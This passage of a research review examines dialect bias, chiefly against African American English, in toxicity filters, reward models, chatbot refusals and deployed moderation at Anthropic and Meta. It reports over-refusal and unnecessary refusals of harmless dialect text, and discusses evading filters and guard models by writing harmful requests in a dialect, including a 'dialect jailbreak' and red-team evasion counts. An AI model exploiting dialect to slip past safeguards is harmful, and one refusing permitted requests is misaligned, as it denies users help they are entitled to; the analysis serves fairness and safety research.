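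On the Founta data, the ensemble reduced the false positive rate on African American English (AAE) tweets from 22.9% to 18.3%, with overall accuracy unchanged at 94.3%. The test set had only about 17 non-toxic AAE tweets, so the improvement averages less than one tweet per run over ten runs. The share of toxic-labelled AAE tweets that were missed rose from 0.1% to 1.6%.

### Choosing between accuracy and balance

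Each of these methods produces one classifier with a fixed compromise between overall accuracy and balance between dialects. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives moderators a range of compromises to choose from. It searches for the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers that can't improve on either measure without getting worse on the other. A classifier off the frontier is a poor choice because another setting is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

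Each point on the frontier corresponds to a weight α between 0 and 1 in the goal

α · (overall accuracy) + (1 − α) · (balance between dialects).

The researchers measured balance as the squared difference between the classifier's average loss on AAE and its average loss on SAE. They used loss because training needs a measure that changes smoothly as the classifier changes, and a count of errors doesn't. A second program learned how the best settings change with α, so the researchers didn't have to guess the right weight in advance.

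These are the results for a BERT classifier on the Davidson data.

| α | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, SAE | FPR, AAE | FPR, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 94.3% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.8% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| 0 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the dialect gap from 8.6 points to 4.1 and reduces accuracy by about a quarter of a point. Lowering α to 0 reduces accuracy by about the same amount again and cuts the gap to 1.5 points, but nearly half of that second reduction in the gap comes from flagging more harmless text in Standard American English.

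A moderator should therefore look at the number of people affected as well as the gap. The test set had about 60 non-toxic AAE tweets and 770 non-toxic SAE ones. Between α = 1 and α = 0, wrongly flagged AAE tweets fell from about 8 to 5, while wrongly flagged SAE tweets rose from about 36 to 56. On a forum where AAE made up more than 37% of harmless posts, the same change in rates would reduce total false positives. Moderators of a forum with few AAE speakers might still choose α = 0 because they consider errors against those speakers more serious, but there would be more errors overall.

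Equal accuracy is also a strange goal for this dataset. Only 3.3% of the AAE tweets are labeled non-toxic, so a classifier could reach about 97% accuracy on AAE by flagging every tweet. Judging by the figures, recall on AAE rose from about 88% to 91% as α fell, while recall on SAE dropped from about 94% to 91%. So most of the gain in AAE accuracy came from flagging more AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic, and many of those labels may be wrong. Kovatchev and colleagues suggest that future work could balance false positive rates directly, which would suit moderation better.

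The published version, *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to two datasets and compares three measures of fairness. Gupta and colleagues argue that people may not know which compromise they want until they see how the system performs under several. Maria De-Arteaga, a co-author, told Gallaga in *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI* that designers may also need to adapt such algorithms to the content they moderate.

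### How much dialect text does a filter need?

Kim and colleagues followed their audit of image-prompt filters with a retraining experiment. They trained DistilBERT, the model behind the NSFW-T filter, on their own prompts, varying the share written in dialect while keeping the total at roughly 4,150. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, so the filter couldn't score well by memorizing the same prompt in another dialect.

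They compared four kinds of training:

- Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all prompts, drawn at random.
- Balanced batches keep the same prompts and the same loss but draw equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties and two labels.
- GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, also draws equally but concentrates on the group with the highest loss.
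- Fully balanced data replaces most of the SAE prompts, so that each variety makes up a sixth of the training set.

GroupDRO resembles adversarial training. Instead of the worst altered version of each text, it minimises

max over groups g of the average of L(f(x), y) for the texts in g.

The table gives the average size of the difference in FPR between each dialect and SAE, in percentage points, over ten runs.

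| SAE share of training prompts | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 | – | – |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 99.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 98.5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 98.0% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 97.5% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16.7% (fully balanced) | 0.00 | – | – |

At 99.5% Standard American English, balanced batches removed 2.24 points of the dialect gap, and adding the worst-group objective removed only another 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from balanced exposure. This is useful for developers because changing how batches are drawn is much simpler than changing the loss.

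But the results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation at 99.5% was 6.8 points for ordinary training and 5.6 for balanced batches, larger than the averages. With ten runs of each, a difference of 2.24 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that GroupDRO's objective adds much, but weaker evidence that balanced batches help.

Adding dialect prompts had a clearer effect. At 99.5% SAE, the training set had only about 21 dialect prompts, or four per dialect. Doubling that to about 42 nearly closed the gap, even with ordinary training. Recall hardly differed between dialects in any version of the experiment, so the smaller gap didn't come from missing more harmful dialect prompts.

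A toxicity classifier would almost certainly need more examples, because this task was unusually easy. Average accuracy was above 99.9% for nearly every filter that had at least 1% dialect prompts. The harmless prompts are mostly strings of photographic terms about everyday scenes, while the harmful ones come from a different source and often read as ordinary prose, so a filter could do well by telling the two styles apart. The same language model wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing. Lucas and colleagues tested disinformation detectors, which had a harder task, and found that training on dialect did not close the gap.

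Balanced batches also have to repeat scarce prompts. With 12 equal groups, dialect prompts make up five sixths of each batch on average, so when 99.5% of the training prompts are SAE, the filter trains on each dialect prompt about 167 times as often as in ordinary training. It could memorise a few prompts instead of learning the dialect, particularly on a harder task.

### Treating dialect as variation to handle

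Dialect robustness can also mean that a model gives the right answer however people phrase their text. Two methods from other areas of language processing aim for this, but neither was designed for safety filters or tested on one.

Tan and colleagues trained a question-answering model on questions with altered inflections. Running their attack on the whole training set would have been too slow, so they counted how often each inflection had fooled the model on the evaluation questions, then inserted inflections into the training questions at the same frequencies. Because they also used the evaluation questions to measure the improvement, the result may slightly overstate it.

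The loss in performance on unaltered sentences was larger for English-to-French translation. The attack lowered the original model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to a human translation, from 43.2 to 20.6. After training, the model scored 31.4 under attack, but its score on unaltered sentences fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Tan and colleagues also compare their method to treating a symptom, because a developer has to repeat it for every new dataset.

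They found that, under attack, a model that could reply "no answer" lost 21.5% of its score on answerable questions, compared with 9.8% for a version that always had to answer. Unfamiliar grammar seems to have pushed the model towards its default response. The Bangla guard that held back uncertain prompts may have refused so many in regional dialects for a similar reason.

Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, tried to avoid retraining for every task. They used adapters, small trainable modules placed between the layers of a language model whose other parameters stay fixed. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based translator, converted 1,000 SAE sentences into a dialect. The researchers then trained an adapter to minimise the distance between the representations of each pair:

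‖r(SAE sentence) − r(dialect sentence)‖.

Training changes only the dialect representation and keeps the SAE one fixed, so dialect wordings can't degrade the standard ones, as they can in paraphrase training. The loss also included a term from an adversary trained to distinguish the two varieties, but removing that term lowered the final score by only 0.3 points.

At test time, the dialect adapter works together with an adapter trained for a particular task in SAE. On seven language-understanding tasks, the average score for AAE rose from 74.7 to 77.5, compared with 83.5 for SAE. Scores rose by 3.9 points for Singaporean English, 0.4 for Nigerian English and 0.3 for Indian English.

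A single task, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, accounts for 2.2 points of the 2.8-point average AAE gain. Its score rose from 14.1 to 29.5. On sentiment analysis, probably the closest of the seven tasks to toxicity detection, the score fell from 92.1 to 91.9. Adding dialect versions of each task's own training data worked better, averaging 80.8, but a developer has to do that separately for every task. All of these scores are for software-generated dialect, so they may not carry over to what people write.

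Kim and colleagues suggest putting an adapter like this in front of several image filters that share the same text representation, but they haven't tested the idea. A filter would also have to identify the dialect first, since each adapter handles only one dialect. *DADA* (2023) avoids this step by combining nearly 200 adapters, each trained on a single linguistic feature.

### Evading a filter by writing in dialect

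If a filter flags text in a dialect less readily, people can evade the filter by writing harmful text in that dialect. They don't need to speak the dialect well, because the filter only has to detect a few of its features.

The ensemble of Halevy and colleagues is particularly exposed because its AAE classifier can cancel a flag but never add one. For text that the dialect model labels AAE,

recall = (share flagged by the general classifier) × (share of those also flagged by the AAE classifier).

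The ensemble can therefore never catch more harmful AAE than the general classifier alone. In one run, its errors included three toxic tweets that the dialect model had mistaken for AAE. One was a racist imitation of Black speech, and another used heavy abbreviations, which the researchers think may have been an attempt to avoid moderation. The general classifier had flagged two of the three, but the AAE classifier let them through. The researchers note that the usual 80% cut-off for AAE would have kept all three from reaching the AAE classifier.

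But lower recall on AAE helps an evader only if it falls below recall on standard English. On the Founta data, the ensemble missed 1.6% of toxic AAE tweets and 10.1% of toxic SAE tweets, so switching to AAE would have been a bad strategy. On a combined hate speech dataset, the objection is justified, because the ensemble missed 79.5% of hateful AAE tweets and 54.9% of hateful SAE tweets. The general classifier alone missed 52.4% of hateful AAE tweets there, which made it much safer than the ensemble.

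A filter can also have this weakness without any debiasing, as OpenAI's moderation service does in AAE and Jamaican English.

Measuring recall in each dialect would reveal the problem, and the lowest figure matters more than the average because an evader can choose the dialect. Xia and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report only overall accuracy or F1, which could hide a large drop in recall on AAE. Kim and colleagues measured recall by dialect, and with their retrained filters, an evader would gain almost nothing by switching between the six varieties. They did not test dialects missing from the training data or dialect text with deliberate misspellings.

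Recall on AAE also depends on who labels the text. In the run that Halevy and colleagues examined, the ensemble missed ten AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic. The researchers judged five harmless and were unsure about two, so only the three already described were clear failures. Under the original labels, a filter that correctly passes harmless AAE can appear to miss abuse.

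## Experiments on language models filtered or trained with safety classifiers

AI developers also use safety classifiers, or the labelled data behind them, to remove toxic pages from training text, steer language models away from toxic wording, and train reward models that score a chatbot's answers. A classifier that flags harmless AAE too readily could therefore affect a language model during development.

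The studies of these practices compare dialects, but none tests whether a model became harder to evade. In the experiment closest to hardening, from 2021, the model's disadvantage on African American English (AAE) grew as researchers increased the strength of a detoxification method.

### Filtering the training text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly of web pages. Developers usually filter the pages beforehand with lists of banned words and classifiers for language, toxicity and quality.

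Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to estimate how much AAE remains in 12 open text collections. Excluding one that keeps only educational pages, the share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which was filtered relatively little. These shares describe only the text left after filtering and don't measure how much AAE the filters removed, because AAE may have been rare on the original pages too.

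C4, a widely used text dataset, is a better test because it is available both with and without filtering by its block list of offensive words. The removal rates below are calculated from the paper's document counts.

| Documents | Without block list | With block list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Classed as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The block list removed documents classed as AAE at almost five times the overall rate. Although the list contains only words, it also changed the mix of grammatical constructions in the remaining text. Copula omission, as in "he running", was the most common AAE construction without the list but became far less prominent when the list was applied.

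Some of the text the list removed was not worth keeping. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics rated a sample of the C4 documents, and the list had removed many that they considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a language model to produce. But the raters hardly agreed with each other on those two questions, so it is hard to say what a fair filter would have kept.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters, which are less crude than a block list, on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of them gave AAE pages lower average scores than white-aligned pages, which makes AAE pages more likely to be removed. The comparison uses average scores without a cut-off, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

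The result also depends on the dialect model, which works poorly on web pages. The "AAE" pages in this test had a dialect score of at least 0.8. When the raters checked C4 documents, they found features of AAE in 45% of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those scoring above 0.9. Many of the documents without such features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A quality filter should reject a list of search terms, so some of the apparent bias may come from filters correctly rejecting such pages.

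A second test avoided this problem by using text from known sources. Of the 16 filters, 11 favoured transcripts of spoken AAE over tweets and hip-hop lyrics, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. The transcripts have plenty of AAE grammar but few of the distinctive words and spellings found in tweets and lyrics. This fits the earlier evidence from toxicity classifiers that vocabulary matters more than grammar, although the three sources also differ greatly in length. The filters' treatment of transcripts offers developers little reassurance, because such transcripts are scarce online.

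Filtering can also affect later safety classifiers, because developers build guard models on pretrained language models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from the training data made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. If a guard model is built on a model trained on filtered text, its pretraining data might contain little abuse and little AAE, which could plausibly lead to more false positives on AAE, more missed abuse, or both.

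### Detoxifying older models

Before chatbots became common, researchers tried to stop language models from producing abuse by "detoxifying" them. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, a model from 2019:

- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text, so that it forgets toxic language.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal representation while it writes.
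- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four relied on comments that Jigsaw had collected and crowdworkers had labelled. The researchers then measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token),

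where a token is a word or piece of a word. They used harmless tweets in AAE and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English.

The original GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on AAE tweets as on white-aligned ones. As the researchers increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. At that point the model was nearly useless for predicting AAE, giving each token of an AAE tweet, on a geometric average, about one four-hundredth of the probability it gave each token of a white-aligned tweet.

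This resembles lowering a classifier's threshold. A stricter setting has a larger effect on any language the training labels associate with toxicity, including AAE. PPLM had a similar effect with identity terms, multiplying perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with continuations from the original GPT-2, for 50 prompts in African American English (AAE) and 50 in white-aligned English. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but they strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in AAE. Crowdworkers chose the continuation from GeDi, one of the detoxified models, as more relevant half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones.

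The paired tweets differ in more than dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined the dataset they came from and found that the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions had also made them more formal. They had often dropped swear words too, and the AAE tweet contained more swearing in more than 10% of pairs. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to separate out toxic tweets, which should have removed much of the swearing but not the difference in formality. Some of the rise to 400 may therefore come from informal writing in general.

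The experiment is mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 was a weak model, and developers now rely on human feedback to shape chatbots' answers.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have ranked, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This training can carry errors in the reward model over into the chatbot's usual behavior.

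Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when

score(prompt, better answer) > score(prompt, worse answer).

The researchers translated the prompts and both answers into AAE, using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules based on pronunciation. All 17 reward models became less accurate, by about four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

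The published examples include errors toward both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in the standard version but scored the answer "1234" higher in the AAE version. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another reward model switched from favoring a sympathetic answer to favoring a flat refusal.

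These examples don't show that chatbots treat AAE speakers differently, because the answers changed as well as the prompts. The question about the dog was identical in both versions, so only the dialect of the answers can explain that switch. The PIN example may have a similar cause. Translation adds AAE features to a refusal but can't add any to "1234", so a reward model that penalizes AAE wording would penalize only the refusal. Chatbots normally answer in standard English, where this particular error would not arise.

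All 17 reward models scored the standard versions of answers higher than the machine-translated AAE versions, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed for human-written pairs, mostly tweets. Nine models scored the AAE text higher, six scored the standard text higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs had no prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model, but the contrast suggests that unnatural translation explains part of the gap on machine-translated text.

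In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same correct answers to reasoning problems worded in either standard English or AAE. The differences in score were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. Scores were higher with standard wording for algorithm problems, but higher with AAE wording for logic and planning problems. These problems don't test safety, but the result makes a uniform penalty on AAE prompts look unlikely, and it fits the idea that the dialect of the answer contributed substantially to the earlier findings.

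Mire and colleagues also found that reward models gave higher scores to standard English answers even when the prompt was in AAE. It is less clear whether this harms AAE speakers, since a chatbot can understand AAE well without imitating it. They cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAE as less trustworthy than one that wrote in standard English.

### Refusals by dialect and by stated identity

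A chatbot can also refuse a request without a separate classifier. Irti Haq and Belén Saldías studied this in *Dialect vs Demographics*, using over 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics.

The researchers varied the instruction that came before each opening. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in AAE (beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or Singlish. The control was a plain instruction in standard English.

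Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone.

| Instruction | Responses counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| Biography, Black man | 28.9% |
| Biography, white man | 20.7% |
| Biography, Singaporean man | 18.8% |
| No biography, AAE | 5.4% |
| No biography, standard English (control) | 4.5% |
| No biography, Singlish | 0.8% |

Singlish brought refusals close to zero, as the paper reports for its "dialect jailbreak", but AAE produced slightly more refusals than the control (119 against 100, out of 2,201 prompts each). AAE shows a large drop only when compared with prompts that include a biography. Removing the biography lowers refusals about as much in standard English, so the AAE wording can't be the reason. The paper's near-zero figure for AAE is a statistical model's prediction, and most prompts rarely led to a refusal in any version.

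The biographies had a much clearer effect. Even the white biography raised refusals from 4.5% to 20.7%, and changing "White" to "Black" added another eight points. The eight-point difference is the fairer measure of racial bias, because the two instructions differ by one word.

However, only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were explicit refusals on policy grounds, and the white biography received the most of these, with 15. The other 1,705 (98%) were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to a fragment like "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". Haq and Saldías argue that real confusion would affect every version equally, so the difference must come from the stated identity. The difference is good evidence that identity changed Gemma's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a safety mechanism caused the change.

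The paper also reports that dialect led to less sanitised answers. The researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer portrays its subject negatively, then subtracted the same estimate for the original Wikipedia text. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers to the AAE instruction scored 0.006 higher than answers to the control. The difference for Singlish was 0.016, and both differences are very small. One of the blunt answers quoted as a response to dialect, about a former congressman's corruption conviction, is listed in the paper's appendix as Qwen's response to the control.

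The experiment is also limited because only the instruction was in dialect, while the Wikipedia text stayed in standard English. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguists' descriptions, but native speakers did not write them. The experiment also used a single sentence to represent AAE, so another wording might give a different refusal rate.

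*Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, a small forum study from December 2025, tested requests written entirely in AAE. It gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct two dialect versions of each request, such as how to make money quickly, and used GPT-4o to score ten answers to each version. The scores were nearly identical in the two dialects. With one model and a handful of prompts, the study can rule out only a large difference.

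Identity terms also affect refusals when they name the target of a harmful request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write abusive content about 41 groups, changing only the group's name. The models refused more often for Mexican targets than for French or Canadian ones. They should have refused every request, so a lower refusal rate means they missed more harmful requests. The experiment did not test the effect of the user's own dialect.

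Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of answers, so a chatbot could answer every AAE prompt and still serve AAE speakers badly. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised dialects of English. The difference was larger when the prompts contained typos.

### Why a filter and a chatbot can err in opposite directions

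Gemma's low refusal rate for AAE instructions is compatible with the evidence that toxicity classifiers over-flag AAE. A toxicity classifier may have learned from its labels to give AAE higher scores. A chatbot instead learns to refuse certain kinds of request. If most of the requests in its training were in standard English, it might fail to recognise a harmful one in AAE and answer it.

How a single model treats AAE can depend on the task. Nearly all the language models that Törnberg tested were more likely to label messages toxic if they were written in AAE. But labelling a message requires judging its wording, whereas answering a request depends mostly on what the user wants, so the same model could rate an AAE message as toxic and still answer a harmless question in AAE.

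When a product combines an input guard with a chatbot, their errors add up in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal, as these invented figures show.

| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts: guard flags | 4% | 14% |
| Harmless prompts: chatbot refuses the rest at a rate of | 3% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts blocked in total | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Harmful prompts: guard flags | 60% | 60% |
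| Harmful prompts: chatbot refuses the rest at a rate of | 80% | 50% |
| Harmful prompts blocked in total | 92% | 80% |

Each total is 1 − (1 − g)(1 − c), where g is the share that the guard flags and c is the share of the remainder that the chatbot refuses. The chatbot alone refuses AAE prompts less often than SAE prompts, but the guard and chatbot together block more than twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in SAE. They also let through more of the harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE.

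A developer who looked only at the totals for harmful prompts might lower the guard's threshold, even though the weakness is in the chatbot. Testing the guard and the chatbot separately in each dialect would show which one to retrain.

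## Records from deployed moderation systems

Anthropic and Meta have both published figures on how often their filters block real users. The figures give some idea of how much hardening harms users in general, but neither company breaks them down by dialect, so they can't show whether it harms dialect speakers more.

### Anthropic's filters for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models designed to stop the company's Claude chatbots from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which combined an input guard with an output guard that could cut off Claude's answer midway. The developers wrote lists of forbidden and permitted topics, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples for each topic. They then translated, paraphrased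 or disguised some of the forbidden and permitted examples.

The first prototype was hard to evade but impractical, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version with a similar target had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. It also blocked more of the attacks that testers had used against the prototype, although nobody had yet designed attacks against the new version. The developers improved robustness and reduced refusals together by expanding the list of permitted topics, adding more varied training examples and resetting the thresholds.

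When the developers hardened classifiers by training them on all the successful attacks that a program had generated, the classifiers refused too many harmless prompts. The developers then kept only the attacks that had produced a truly harmful answer and added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous topics.

The paper's best-known figure is for a version that covered only chemical weapons. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

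Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that judges each answer together with the prompt. A linear probe, which is a very cheap classifier that uses Claude's own internal activity as its input, scores every exchange. About 5.5% of exchanges score high enough to go to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

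The researchers tested the classifier in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without blocking anything. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also compared four designs. In the table, an evasion is serious if it drew detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions.

| Design | Serious evasions found | Attempts by testers | Real queries refused |
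|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The later designs seem harder to evade than the first and refused fewer queries, although there were too few serious evasions to rank the last three. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but this exaggerates the improvement because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, each of which can contain many queries.

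These rates include correct refusals as well as mistakes. Very few users ask for help with such weapons, so the newest system's overall false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

### How a low average can hide a heavy burden

The chemical weapons version from 2025 flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of school and college knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written by experts. Because few people type exam questions into a chatbot, the researchers also tested 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry. Beyond the conversations that Claude itself refused, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% of the total, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic.

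Larger classifiers usually made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness. This suggests that smaller classifiers flagged harmless questions partly because they misinterpreted them. The same could happen with a dialect that a classifier handles poorly.

The newer system may have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even with each set to refuse 0.1% of general chats. The larger classifier can correct some of the probe's mistakes, but the probe still contributes 55% of the final score. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the finished system's refusal rate for science requests.

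The same thing could happen to a group of speakers. Let s be the group's share of traffic, g the rate at which the system refuses the group, and r the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is

R = s · g + (1 − s) · r.

Suppose that the overall rate is 0.05% and that a group sending 1% of traffic has 1% of its queries refused. Then

0.05% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × r,

so r is about 0.04%, and the group's refusal rate is about 25 times everyone else's. If the system treated the group like everyone else, the overall rate would be 0.04% instead of 0.05%. That is a smaller change than the difference between some of the designs in the table, so nobody would notice the problem from the average. The average does set an upper limit, because g can't exceed R/s, but here the limit is 5%.

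A small random sample wouldn't reveal the problem either. Among 5,000 conversations, about 50 would come from the group. If the system refused 1% of the group's conversations, there would be a 60% chance of finding no refusals among those 50. A month of production traffic would contain enough of the group's queries, but the operator would need a way to identify them.

Dialect may matter less for these filters than for toxicity classifiers. The filters are built to detect requests for dangerous knowledge, so swearing and reclaimed slurs have little effect on the result, and a question about making a nerve agent uses much the same technical vocabulary in any dialect of English.

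Dialect could plausibly cause refusals under the 2025 instructions, which told the prompt classifier to flag completely unintelligible text and any attempt to teach the chatbot a new language. A modern language model should understand most AAE, but it might have more trouble with a creole in heavily phonetic spelling. A user who explained some creole words to the chatbot could also appear to be setting up a code. Neither paper tested these possibilities.

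### How Meta counts its mistakes

Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram are more relevant to the dialect question because they cover hate speech and harassment. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and that about one in ten removals was a mistake. The two estimates differ because the first divides the mistaken removals by everything people posted, which makes it close to an FPR, while the second divides the same mistakes by everything Meta removed.

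Meta now emphasises precision, the share of removals that are correct. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the same report, Meta credits large language models with helping to reduce the nudity and sexual activity remaining on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08%. The overall figures suggest that Meta caught more of this content without making removals less accurate.

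The precision figure covers all kinds of violation, so precision for nudity alone could have fallen. The estimate of how much violating content remained could also be too low. Meta had announced that it would start using AI to help measure this, and if similar models remove content and measure what is left, the measurement could miss the same posts that the removal missed.

Even measuring precision separately for each dialect would not be enough to find a dialect gap. Suppose Meta removes 10,000 of every million posts in one variety of English and 30,000 of every million in another, with a precision of 91% in both, meaning that 91% of removals are correct. It would wrongly remove 900 posts per million in the first variety and 2,700 in the second, so a harmless post in the second would be about three times as likely to be removed.

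Precision also depends on people's judgements. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a sample of removed posts, two people may check the same post, and a third settles disagreements. This catches careless mistakes, but if the reviewers all misread AAE in the same way, as many annotators in the label studies seem to have done, the wrong removal counts as correct. The samples cover several languages, but Meta's description does not mention dialects.

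According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Spam would dominate any combined precision figure, so Meta estimates the mistakes for each kind of harm separately and then adds them up. The same reasoning applies to dialects, but when a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader one, which for a small dialect would probably be English as a whole.

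A moderation system can also make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how, in January 2025, the company began to focus its automated searches on illegal and severe content and to rely more on users' reports for milder violations. Meta then announced that its mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain the calculation, and that its spam removals had also halved, from 730 million to 366 million. If Meta was counting mistakes rather than measuring their rate, removing half as much content could halve the count without any gain in accuracy.

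### Meta's shift to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would gradually replace much of its outside review workforce with more advanced AI. Meta's *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also states that the systems can adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures". People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

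Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the 90% as the planned share of review work for certain formats by the end of the year, not a share of staff.

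In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that AI moderation was already causing errors with political consequences, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They said teams had been cut by half or two thirds and the tools handled nuance poorly, especially outside English. Meta replied that in tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations.

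Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on AAE posts. An AI system that made 870 mistakes in total would match Meta's figure even if its mistakes on AAE posts doubled to 100.

The employees have direct experience of the systems, but the article gives no error rates. It does report that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but some of those takedowns may have been correct, and the group may have received more reports as it became better known.

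Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. The company did not link the bug to hardening or to any dialect. Its announcement includes no test results to support its claim about what the systems can do with slang and subcultures.

Older evidence comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which York and McSherry (2026) cite in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. According to the documents, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. York and McSherry don't explain what the percentage is a share of, so it can't be compared with a false positive rate. They also cite a 2025 report that found errors in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, which arose partly because companies had hired few annotators who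 spoke them.

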